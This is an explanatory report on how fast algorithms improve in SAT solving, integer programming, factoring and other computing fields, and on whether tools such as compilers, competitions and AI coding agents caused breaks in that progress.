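# Did new tools speed up algorithmic progress? The records of SAT solving, integer programming and other computing fields

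## What counts as algorithmic progress, and what would a break caused by a new tool look like?

Algorithmic progress is better performance on the same problems and the same hardware that comes from better methods or better implementation. If a program from 2005 needs an hour to solve a problem and its 2020 successor needs a minute on the same machine, the sixtyfold speedup is algorithmic progress. A few computing fields have records of it going back decades, because researchers kept old programs and test problems and can still run them. The best records come from SAT solving, linear and integer programming, and computer chess.

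Many people now look at those records because of machine learning. Its researchers have begun to work with AI coding agents, programs built on language models that write, run and debug code with little supervision, and nobody is sure how much these tools speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an eleven-week investigation by METR, a safety research organisation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the central estimate that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate covers one company and about one year, but the records of older fields are long enough to check whether the pace changed after compilers, benchmark libraries, competitions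 and automated testing arrived.

### SAT, LP and MIP

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true for some choice of true and false values for its variables. Suppose a meeting needs Ann or Ben, cannot have both, and must include Cy if it includes Ben. Inviting Ann alone meets all three conditions. If Ann and Cy are away, no guest list works, because Ben would have to come and so would Cy. Three people allow only eight lists, but 300 people allow about 2 × 10^90, so a solver cannot try them all. Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a search that records a new constraint after each dead end to avoid reaching the same one again.

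Linear programming (LP) means optimising a linear objective under linear constraints. For example, a workshop has 24 hours of labour and 6 panels of wood. A desk takes 6 hours and 1 panel and earns 5. A cabinet takes 4 hours and 2 panels and earns 4. The best plan is 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets, which earns 21.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP, or MILP in some sources) is LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. The plan can no longer include half a cabinet, and rounding does not give the best answer. Making 3 desks and 2 cabinets takes 26 hours, which is more than the limit, while 3 desks and 1 cabinet earn only 19. The best whole-number plan is 4 desks and no cabinets, which earns 20. A MIP solver finds it by branching. It solves the LP, splits the problem into a case with at most 1 cabinet and a case with at least 2, solves an LP for each, and splits again where fractions remain.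 Much of the progress in MIP consists of needing fewer cases. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) report that on one test problem a solver from around 2001 worked through 687,056 cases and a current one through 915.

### Measuring at fixed hardware

The most direct way to measure progress is to run old and new programs on the same machine. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, collected the source code of SAT competition winners going back to 1992, patched it to work with a single modern compiler, and ran every solver on the same 2016 processors. Because the old solvers also benefit from compiler improvements since 1992, the measured progress excludes those improvements. Koch and colleagues ran the old LP and MIP solvers as the vendors had shipped them, so their comparison includes compiler gains. Lars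 Kotthoff, in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), timed SAT solvers from five successive years on the same 400 problems and hardware, and warned that performance can rise because of more efficient implementation as well as better ideas. This report counts better implementation as progress because it is one of the things a new tool might help with.

Measured algorithmic progress depends heavily on which computer runs the test. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and recent solvers on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, allowing 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. On the 1999 computer, Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 73 problems and MapleSat19, from 2019, solved 77. Glucose, another recent solver, solved 106. On the 2019 computer, Grasp solved 76 and MapleSat19 solved 195. Programmers write for the memory and processors they have,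 so the effects of hardware and algorithms can't be fully separated, as Fichte and colleagues concede.

Such runs give two kinds of score. The first is the number of problems solved within a time limit. It can account for problems that the old programs never finish, but it doesn't measure speed-ups on problems they could already solve within the limit, and it stops rising once the set becomes easy. The second is the time per problem, which gives a speed-up factor, but only for problems that both generations finish.

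PAR-2 is the average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit, so lower is better. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* set a limit of 5,000 seconds and rank solvers by the sum of these times, which gives the same order as the average. LP and MIP developers prefer the shifted geometric mean. Hans Mittelmann, who has run independent solver benchmarks at Arizona State University for decades, explains in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019) that it is calculated by adding a shift, usually 10 seconds, to each running time, multiplying the N results together, taking the N-th root, and subtracting the shift. The shift stops very short times from skewing the average. Timeouts are customarily counted as the time limit.

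Take five invented running times with a limit of 5,000 seconds: 2, 10, 90 and 1,000 seconds, and one timeout. PAR-2 is (2 + 10 + 90 + 1,000 + 10,000) / 5, or about 2,220 seconds. The shifted geometric mean is the fifth root of 12 × 20 × 100 × 1,010 × 5,010, minus 10, or about 155 seconds. Two imaginary improvements then look very different depending on the score:

| Solver | Running times (seconds) | PAR-2 | Shifted geometric mean |
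|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 10, 90, 1,000, timeout | 2,220 | 155 |
| Solves the hard problem | 2, 10, 90, 1,000, 4,000 | 1,020 | 148 |
| Twice as fast on the rest | 1, 5, 45, 500, timeout | 2,110 | 108 |

Solving the one hard problem cuts PAR-2 by 54% and the shifted geometric mean by 5%. Halving the times on the other four problems cuts PAR-2 by 5% and the shifted geometric mean by 30%. A large jump in one kind of record may therefore barely show in the other.

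Real data show the same sensitivity on a larger scale. Koch and colleagues compared MIP solvers about twenty years apart on one benchmark set. The calculated speed-up was 37-fold with a one-hour limit and unsolved problems counted at the limit. For the same solvers, it rose to 8,125-fold with a 24-hour limit and unsolved problems counted at 100 times the limit. Their remedy, which is also useful for reading the other records, is to report the speed-up on problems that both generations solve and, separately, the share that only the new solvers can solve.

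### The tools, and two ways they can act

A tooling shift is the arrival of something that researchers work with. The kinds considered here are:

- benchmark sets and competitions, meaning fixed collections of test problems and contests on them;
- shared code, such as a solver whose source anyone may copy and modify;
- compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, and numerical libraries, which supply ready-made routines for tasks like matrix arithmetic;
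- automated testing, which puts each proposed change through many trials before developers accept it;
- proof checkers, separate programs that verify a solver's written reasoning when it reports that no solution exists;
- AI coding agents.

CDCL is not on the list, and neither is any other new algorithm. Those are the progress whose causes are in question.

A new tool can have a direct effect by making the same algorithm run faster. If a better compiler speeds up a solver, for example, the gain appears as soon as the solver is recompiled. This effect is easy to isolate, because anyone can build one solver with two compilers and time both. A tool can also have an indirect effect by helping people find better algorithms sooner. For example, a developer who can catch wrong answers quickly with a proof checker may try riskier ideas, even though the checker itself doesn't make the solver faster.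 Indirect effects take longer to appear and are hard to test by experiment, because nobody can rerun the field's history without the tool.

They also pass through several steps, and each step can dilute them, so a tool can greatly change how everyone in a field works and still have only a faint effect on the field's record. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that speed up AI research and shows that the net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The same multiplication applies to a simple chain without a loop. If 10% more testing capacity leads developers to try 5% more ideas, and 10% more ideas make solvers 4% faster, the elasticities are 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.2, so 10% more testing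 capacity makes solvers about 2% faster.

### Level jumps and slope changes

A break is a visible departure from a record's earlier trend. It can be a level jump (a one-time gain after which progress continues at the old rate) or a slope change (a lasting change in the yearly rate of improvement). The difference matters a lot for forecasting because only a slope change compounds.

Suppose a field has long improved by 20% a year, close to the 22% that Koch and colleagues calculate for MIP. A new tool arrives just after year 0, when performance is 100. The table shows performance over the next ten years if the tool has no effect, if it doubles performance once in year 1, and if it raises the yearly improvement to 30%.

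| Year | No break | Single 2x jump | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 144 | 288 | 169 |
| 3 | 173 | 346 | 220 |
| 4 | 207 | 415 | 286 |
| 5 | 249 | 498 | 371 |
| 6 | 299 | 597 | 483 |
| 7 | 358 | 717 | 627 |
| 8 | 430 | 860 | 816 |
| 9 | 516 | 1,032 | 1,060 |
| 10 | 619 | 1,238 | 1,379 |

With clean yearly readings, the doubling is obvious at once. A rise from 20% to 30% a year takes longer to see, because it puts the field only 8% above the old trend after one year and 17% after two. Koch and colleagues report that running times on their test machine often varied by 25% or more, because modern processors change their clock speed with the load. Reordering the constraints of a MIP model can also change its running time. Averaging over many problems removes much of this noise, so 25% is a strict threshold for a whole record, but the faster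 rate needs three years to exceed it.

Distinguishing the jump from the faster rate can take much longer. The two columns stay within 25% of each other from year 6 to the end of the table, and they cross between years 8 and 9. Comparing only a year-0 program with a year-9 program would show roughly a tenfold gain in either case. Many of the best studies compare just one old generation with one new one in this way. They measure the total gain well but cannot show when a break occurred between the two generations.

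Slow adoption makes a one-time doubling even harder to distinguish from a slope change. If developers take up the tool one by one and the doubling reaches the field gradually over eight years, performance grows by 31% a year during that period. It looks like a slope change until growth returns to 20%.

Medicine's standard method for this problem is segmented regression, which *Systematic Review of Antimicrobial Drug Prescribing in Hospitals* recommends for judging hospital interventions from short series of data. The analyst fits one line to the points before the intervention and another to the points after it, then estimates the sudden shift in level separately from the change in slope. For solver records, one would fit the lines to logarithms, so that steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. The method needs several readings both before and after the intervention, which few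 solver records offer.

### Three tests for a tool's effect

In the following chapters, we credit a tool with a break only if progress shows a jump or a lasting change of slope, the change came after the tool was introduced, and a documented mechanism links the tool to the change.

A jump is real only if it exceeds the noise and still appears under a different score or problem set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates the inputs to research, the research process and its outputs. By October 2026 the company's median researcher was using $2,400 of coding-agent time a day at list prices, and agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These usage figures describe inputs and process, so they are not evidence of a break, which has to appear in the outputs.

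Timing alone is weak evidence that a new tool caused a jump in performance. Biere and colleagues estimate that SAT solving has had a jump every three to five years. If jumps come that often regardless of the tools, a two-year window starting at a random date has a 40% to 67% chance of containing one. A jump's date can also depend on the problems used to measure it. One jump in *The SAT Museum* falls in 2016 on older problem sets and in 2019 on the newest, so it could be placed before or after any tool introduced between those years.

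The case that a tool caused a break therefore depends mostly on showing how it did so. Good evidence would be a developer's account of how the tool led to a particular technique, together with an experiment showing that the gain disappears when the technique is removed. Without this evidence, it is easy to credit a tool with a gain that came from a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several candidate curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, seemingly driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That is a real break, but reasoning models are a new method, and the finding does not show whether any research tool brought the break about sooner.

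Anthropic applies a similar standard to itself. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the doubling is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research rather than to more computing power. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that line. However, "plausibly attributable" is a weaker requirement than a documented mechanism, and outsiders cannot check much of the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

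The tests can also miss a tool that helped. If a tool raised a field's progress from 20% to 22% a year, the record would take more than thirteen years to rise 25% above its old trend, and several other tools would have arrived by then.

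## How fast do algorithms improve across computing as a whole?

Progress on SAT, LP and MIP is unusually well documented, and it may also be unusually fast, since people tend to document the problems on which they are doing well. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors in many areas. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers, and they test the claim on a much broader sample.

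### 113 problems, judged on paper

Sherry and Thompson, both at MIT, listed the problems discussed in 57 textbooks and traced their history through 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 algorithm families, each made up of all the algorithms that solve the same problem. The average family has eight algorithms, but only 1.44 improvements on the first one. To count as an improvement, an algorithm must lower the worst-case running time, which is how fast the number of steps needed for the hardest input of size n grows with n. Constant factors don't matter, so an algorithm that takes 5n² steps ranks equal to one that takes n².

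About half of the families have seen little or no improvement. At the other extreme, 14% have improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. How many families beat hardware depends on the size of the problem:

| Problem size (n) | Families improving faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The maximum subarray problem shows why size matters so much. Given a list of positive and negative numbers, the task is to find the run of neighbouring entries with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −2, the answer is 4, −1, 6, which adds up to 9. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force method that tries every start and end point and adds up the entries from one to the other. He then reduced the work by keeping running totals. Michael Shamos split the list into halves and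 solved each half separately, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that reads the list only once.

| Method | Growth | Steps for n = 1 thousand | Steps for n = 1 million | Steps for n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (1977) | n³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Grenander's improvement (by 1978) | n² | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |
| Shamos (1978) | n log n | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Kadane (1982) | n | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |

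A computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about 32 years to run the brute-force method on a million numbers, and a millisecond to run Kadane's algorithm. The total gain is n² for a list of n numbers, which is 10,000-fold for a hundred numbers and a trillionfold for a million. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, summarises a talk by Jayson Lynch of the MIT group, who put the hardware gain over 30 years at 30,000-fold. That is more than the algorithmic gain on the short list but far less than the gain on the long one, although the algorithms are the same.

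The example also shows why progress on this measure comes in steps. The whole gain came in three steps within five years, and there has been none since, because any exact method must read the list. A trillionfold gain averages 93% a year from 1977 to 2019, but the algorithms never improved at that rate year after year.

The largest gains come from replacing exponential-time methods, in which each added item multiplies the work. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ of them for n = 100. The naive method for building optimal binary search trees, which arrange sorted data so that lookups are quick on average, takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a polynomial-time method, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one that takes n log n steps, or about 660 for n = 100.

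Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement, because both are impractical for large worst-case problems. Every known algorithm for SAT and MIP takes exponential time in the worst case, so decades of better solvers would count as no improvement. Solver developers have made their gains on real SAT and MIP problems, which are usually far easier than the worst case.

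Ignoring constant factors could also overstate progress, if algorithms that are better on paper carried heavier overheads. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts for 65% of their families and found nearly the same gains with and without the constants. Matrix multiplication is an exception. The schoolbook method for multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N³ steps. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the best proved exponent fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.371339 in 2024. For N = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the fall between 1969 and 1990 cuts the work about 53-fold, while the six improvements after 2010 together cut it by 2%. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented the 1990 algorithm or its successors, because the constants are so large.

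### Updates to the MIT data

The MIT group has since extended its database to 118 families and looked at other kinds of progress. Its recent papers still quote the 2021 figures for the speed of exact algorithms. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* that nearly 80% of families have never improved in memory use since their first algorithm. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* that about 20% of problems have benefited from algorithms that accept a limited error in exchange for speed. Some of those gains are very large. Finding the shortest tour through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, whereas an approximate algorithm can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantee a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest.

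The database also shows a slowdown. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson were unsure why, but suggested that some problems had no room left for improvement, that the easy ideas had been used up, or that researchers had moved to approximation. The first explanation has since gained support. Rome and colleagues cite work that found 64% of the surveyed algorithms already had optimal running times, up to constant factors, though Li and colleagues report the finding from the same line of work as around half of the problems. On either figure, no tool could improve running times by more than a constant factor for a large part of the list.

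Li and colleagues describe the history as a series of waves, with exact algorithms for single processors peaking in the 1970s, parallel algorithms in the 1980s, and approximation still growing. The peak for exact algorithms came about two decades before the first SAT competitions.

### Six domains, mostly measured on running programs

Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She wanted to know how quickly an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on algorithms, so she looked for fields where someone had already published performance figures over several years.

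| Domain | What Grace measured | Rate of progress | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Solving times in three competitions | 5–15% a year | None, hardware fixed |
| Chess and Go | Ratings and matches | 50 Elo points a year in chess, one stone a year in Go | About half |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Published estimates of effective speed | Exponential growth | About half |
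| Operations research | Speed of successive solver versions, scores on scheduling problems | Some MIP solvers doubled in speed yearly | Mixed |
| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, language and vision tests | Shrinking gains in percentage points | Not separated |

(Elo points are a rating scale based on game results. In Go, a stone is one unit of the head start that a weaker player receives.)

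Grace's main estimate is that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement. The estimate is rough, because a direct comparison came out near equal only in chess, Go and physics simulation. To separate the effects of hardware and algorithms in Go, she used experiments in which the same program played with increasing computing power. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns, which was consistent with hardware explaining about half of the historical gain. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, repeats the 50 to 100% figure "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) and adds that it had not recently examined the topic carefully.

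Grace also judged that improvements are mostly incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years, though she was thinking mainly of chess, Go and factoring. Gains on individual SAT problems varied widely over two years, and some MIP solver versions gained more than five times as much as others.

### Factoring

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Anyone can check a claimed factoring record by multiplying the factors, so a record is hard to fake.

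AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017) revises Grace's data. In 1970, mathematicians could barely factor hard 20-digit numbers. By 1980 they were commonly factoring 50-digit numbers. The record was 116 digits by 1990 and reached 232 in 2009. From 1988 to 2009 the record rose by about 6 digits a year, and a new record came every 1.6 years on average.

The biggest single advance was the last of these, from 200 to 232 digits, equal to more than five years of average progress. It came 4.6 years after the previous record, according to the dates in LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at a French computing laboratory. That is a rate of 7 digits a year, close to the trend, so the size of the advance mostly reflects the long wait between attempts.

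The record then grew more slowly. LORIA lists records of 240 digits in December 2019 and 250 in February 2020. Eric Lu factored a 260-digit number on 3 September 2026, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in an online collection of notable primes (Gudipati, 2026). The record has risen by 28 digits in almost 17 years, or about 1.7 a year.

None of this isolates algorithmic progress. The computing power used for a record rose about ten-thousandfold between 1990 and 2010, while the price of computing fell about a hundred-thousandfold, so the digits show roughly what people could factor for a given amount of money. Methods can also improve without much change in the digits. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reports that new variants of the algorithm and well-chosen parameters made the 240-digit factorisation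 take significantly less computation than expected from earlier records, an algorithmic gain in a decade when the record barely grew in digits.

Factoring allows a rough check on whether one such tool sped up progress. From 1991 to 2007, RSA Laboratories ran a challenge with published target numbers and cash prizes, which made it both a benchmark set and a competition. The size of the numbers that could be factored grew by about 6.6 digits a year from 1980 to 1990 and by about 6.1 from 1990 to 2009. The first rate is probably overstated, because the 1980 figure describes routine work rather than a record, but there is no sign of a large acceleration after the prizes were introduced. The slowdown began soon after the challenge ended, though I would not conclude much from that timing. AI Impacts lists the relationship between prizes and progress as a question still to be examined.

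### Physics simulation

Grace's physics figures come from a 2004 report in favor of more large-scale simulation at the US Department of Energy. In simulations of magnetic fusion, better software contributed about as much effective speed as better hardware. For spin systems, which model a magnet as a grid of tiny interacting magnets, faster computers brought a thousandfold gain between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms brought a further ten-millionfold gain. That is about 32% a year from hardware and 90% a year from algorithms. The algorithmic gain was therefore nearly three times the hardware gain, well above the range of 50 to 100% of it.

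The people who wrote the report wanted funding for such work, and Grace warns that they probably picked examples with striking progress. She could not tell from the data whether the gains came in jumps. The physics record is therefore useful as an upper range for algorithmic progress, but we can't use it to tell when the rate of progress changed.

### Why one survey finds steps and the other finds curves

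Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic gains as large and infrequent, unlike the smooth growth of hardware, while Grace describes them as incremental. Both can be right because they measure different things.

Sherry and Thompson measure progress by theorems, so a proof that a problem needs only n log n steps counts in full on the day it is published, and their data show no further improvement until the next proof. Grace mostly measures running programs, which also improve through better parameters, tidier code and many small tricks that leave the worst case unchanged. In factoring, AI Impacts notes a small number of new algorithms among smaller changes in implementation. A chart of worst-case running times for factoring would show a few steps, while the record for the largest number factored, measured in digits, rose fairly steadily for two decades.

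Hardware also makes Grace's curves look steadier than the algorithmic progress was. Her factoring and Go records, and much of the long chess record, come from machines that got faster every year, so the curves combine steady hardware growth with uneven algorithmic growth. Progress also looks less even over short periods. In one series of Go matches against young human players, the head start that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but a later three-year stretch brought no progress.

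The performance of running programs is better evidence of a tool's effect than the MIT data. A compiler that doubles the speed of every program changes only a constant factor, so its effect would not appear in the MIT data. A tool could affect those data only by helping someone prove a better bound.

### Does faster hardware produce better algorithms?

If algorithms and hardware really improve at similar rates, the similarity needs explaining. The economist Robin Hanson raised this puzzle in 2013 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading a draft of Grace's report. Huge companies develop chips through large, coordinated research programmes, while algorithms come from many small groups who watch and copy one another. Hanson thought two such different processes were unlikely to keep pace by accident, and the explanation he found most plausible was that improvements in hardware drive improvements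 in algorithms.

This idea has two versions. In the first, researchers have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computing power to try them, so faster machines let them find the good ones sooner. In the second, which Hanson added later, people already know better algorithms, but their overhead makes them useless until machines and problems are big enough.

Good evidence links algorithmic gains to faster hardware. The 2019 SAT solver that Fichte and colleagues tested clearly outperformed its 1996 rival only on a modern computer. In the MIT data, the median gain rises from 6% a year for problems with a thousand items to 28% for problems with a billion, and faster machines let people attempt these larger problems. Gill reports that Lynch called algorithmic gains "intimately intertwined" with hardware.

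The best example of the first version in Grace's report is an email from the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun about the 2012 ImageNet competition in image recognition. Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 25% for others. According to LeCun, the method was old, and the team did better because of a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, which let them train a model in about a week and spend eight months trying out tricks and settings. This is one researcher's view of one result, but it does describe how faster training can lead to better results.

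The most basic objection is that algorithms and hardware may not have improved at similar rates, which would leave no coincidence to explain. Half of the MIT algorithm families have barely improved, while 14% have improved much faster than hardware. The median family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion, so whether the two rates match depends on the size one chooses. The rates in Grace's domains look more alike, but she chose fields with easily available measurements, and such fields are often well known because they progressed quickly.

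The dates in the MIT data also fit poorly with Hanson's prediction that algorithms for single processors would improve more slowly once those processors stopped getting much faster, while parallel algorithms would keep improving. Progress on exact single-processor algorithms peaked in the 1970s, with decades of rapid hardware growth still to come, and progress on parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s. This is evidence against the idea that hardware drives the discovery of theorems, for which a faster computer is often little help. It is much weaker evidence about solvers, whose developers test each change on hundreds of problems. Even if hardware and algorithms improved together, that would not show that one drove the other, since growing demand for computing could have funded both.

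The hypothesis matters for judging tools because hardware kept improving as the tools arrived. If progress on a type of solver sped up after a new testing system appeared, faster machines might have made both the testing and the better algorithms possible. Running old and new solvers on the same computer removes the direct effect of hardware but not this indirect one.

### What the surveys recorded about tools

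Neither survey systematically recorded the tools researchers used. Sherry and Thompson noted the year and running time of each algorithm, but not how its inventors worked. Grace used competitions as sources of data and did not test whether they had sped up progress. She did warn that things people measure may improve faster than things they don't, particularly if the measurements guide their work.

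Hanson considered whether better software tools were the common cause of progress in hardware and algorithms. He set the idea aside because such tools play little part in the usual accounts of both fields. One of his readers disagreed and credited specialised programming languages and modern compilers with much of the progress, but neither offered measurements.

Some programmers credited open-source chess engines with a burst of progress, and this is the only claim about a tool that Grace compared with a record. She found no recent general improvement in the ratings that she could attribute to the engines.

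## How much faster have SAT solvers become, and in which years did they jump?

Progress in SAT solving is better documented than progress in almost any other field in those surveys, because researchers have run thirty years of solvers on the same machine. With 5,000 seconds per problem, Chaff, a landmark solver from 2001, solves 47 of the 400 problems in the 2022 competition set. The 2008 version of MiniSat solves 190, and the 2021 competition winner solves 284. These counts come from data that Biere and colleagues released for the SAT Museum.

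### CDCL on a small example

A SAT solver reads a formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of conditions joined by "or", and at least one of them must hold. Here is another guest list, with six possible guests and five rules:

| Rule | As a clause |
|---|---|
| 1. If Ann and Cy come, Dee comes | not Ann, or not Cy, or Dee |
| 2. If Dee comes, Eve comes | not Dee, or Eve |
| 3. If Ann and Dee come, Fay comes | not Ann, or not Dee, or Fay |
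| 4. Eve and Fay cannot both come | not Eve, or not Fay |
| 5. Ben or Eve must come | Ben, or Eve |

A CDCL solver could proceed like this:

1. It guesses that Ann comes. No rule forces anything yet.
2. It guesses that Ben comes. That satisfies rule 5 and forces nothing else.
3. It guesses that Cy comes. Rule 1 now forces Dee to come, rule 2 forces Eve, and rule 3 forces Fay. Eve and Fay together break rule 4, so the solver has hit a dead end.
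4. It traces the causes backwards. Fay had to come because of Ann and Dee, and Eve because of Dee. Ann and Dee therefore can't both come, and the solver records this as a new clause: "not Ann, or not Dee".
5. It drops the guesses about Ben and Cy and keeps only the one about Ann. The new clause immediately rules out Dee, and rule 1 then rules out Cy.
6. It guesses again that Ben comes, and then that Eve does. Rule 4 rules out Fay. Ann, Ben and Eve satisfy every rule.

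The three failed guesses cover 8 of the 64 possible guest lists. The new clause excludes 16, because it applies whether or not Ben and Cy come. In a problem with thousands of variables, one such clause can exclude a vast number of combinations. If a solver reaches a contradiction with no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution.

Solvers before CDCL used a method from the early 1960s called DPLL, after its inventors' initials. DPLL also guesses and follows the forced consequences, but after a dead end it only reverses the latest guess. It records nothing, so it can run into the same contradiction repeatedly. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced CDCL in the mid-1990s with their solver Grasp.

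### What the later techniques save

Solvers spend most of their time following forced consequences. Chaff made this much faster with watched literals (a literal is one of the conditions in a clause). A clause forces something only when all but one of its conditions have failed. The solver can ignore a clause as long as two of its conditions have not failed, so it watches only two conditions per clause. When one of the two fails, the solver looks for another to watch. After most guesses, it therefore does no work on a clause with 50 conditions, and it has no counters to restore when it backtracks.

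Chaff also spent less time choosing each guess. As Biere and colleagues explain, Grasp tried to pick the guess that satisfied the most clauses, which takes a lot of computation at every step. Chaff instead gives each variable an activity score, raises it when the variable is involved in a dead end, and lowers scores over time. Picking the variable with the highest score is quick and keeps the search focused on variables involved in recent dead ends.

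SatELite, from 2005, simplifies the formula before the search by eliminating variables. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, give an example with a variable x in five clauses:

- not x, or a
- not x, or b
- not x, or c
- x, or not a, or not b
- x, or d

Combining each of the first three clauses with each of the last two gives six clauses without x. Two of the six are always true, since one contains both "a" and "not a" and the other both "b" and "not b". The solver can replace the five clauses with the other four: "a or d", "b or d", "c or d", and "c, or not a, or not b". It eliminates a variable only if the number of clauses doesn't grow. Biere and colleagues call variable elimination the most effective preprocessing they have. Since 2009, many solvers have also paused during the search to simplify the formula further, a technique called inprocessing.

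Glucose, which won the competitions of 2011 and 2012, is better at choosing which recorded clauses to keep. A solver records so many clauses that they fill memory and slow down every later step. Glucose scores a clause by the number of separate guesses behind its conditions. In the party example, "not Ann, or not Dee" has a score of 2, because Ann came from the first guess and Dee followed from the third. Clauses with low scores are more likely to force something again soon, so Glucose keeps them and deletes many of the others.

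The most recent of these techniques help a solver decide whether to try true or false first after it picks a variable. In 2007, the solver RSat reused the value the variable last had. CaDiCaL (2019) introduced target phases, which reuse the values from the largest set of choices the search has reached without a contradiction. CaDiCaL and its successor Kissat (2020) combine this with local search, which gives every variable a value and then flips variables one at a time to reduce the number of broken clauses. The CDCL search can then start again from the best values found. This mainly saves time on formulas that have a solution.

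### Thirty years of solvers on one machine

The SAT Museum paper compares 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, on six sets of competition problems. Biere and colleagues wrote nearly 10,000 lines of patches to get the old programs running. Some programs had cut off long clauses without warning, and others were written for 32-bit machines. After the repairs, no two solvers gave contradictory results on any of the six sets.

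The table shows how many problems the landmark solvers solved. The last column adds up the six sets, which contain 2,000 problems in all.

| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2019 set (400) | 2020 set (400) | 2021 set (400) | 2022 set (400) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 2 | 19 | 17 | 24 | 57 | 14 | 133 |
| Grasp (1997) | 3 | 35 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 7 | 79 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 32 | 24 | 51 | 47 | 289 |
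| BerkMin (2003) | 48 | 125 | 48 | 47 | 69 | 77 | 414 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 61 | 153 | 133 | 88 | 141 | 135 | 711 |
| SatELite + MiniSat (2005) | 64 | 156 | 135 | 83 | 118 | 148 | 704 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 178 | 112 | 184 | 190 | 924 |
| Glucose (2011) | 75 | 212 | 187 | 140 | 184 | 191 | 989 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 74 | 203 | 187 | 162 | 196 | 205 | 1,027 |
| abcdSAT (2015) | 75 | 219 | 191 | 150 | 211 | 222 | 1,068 |
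| Maple (2016) | 74 | 217 | 217 | 179 | 228 | 237 | 1,152 |
| Maple (2017) | 77 | 236 | 227 | 181 | 242 | 237 | 1,200 |
| Maple (2019) | 80 | 235 | 234 | 206 | 244 | 245 | 1,244 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 76 | 229 | 231 | 228 | 256 | 266 | 1,286 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 258 | 248 | 276 | 276 | 1,380 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 80 | 245 | 251 | 271 | 284 | 284 | 1,415 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 256 | 277 | 290 | 281 | 1,433 |

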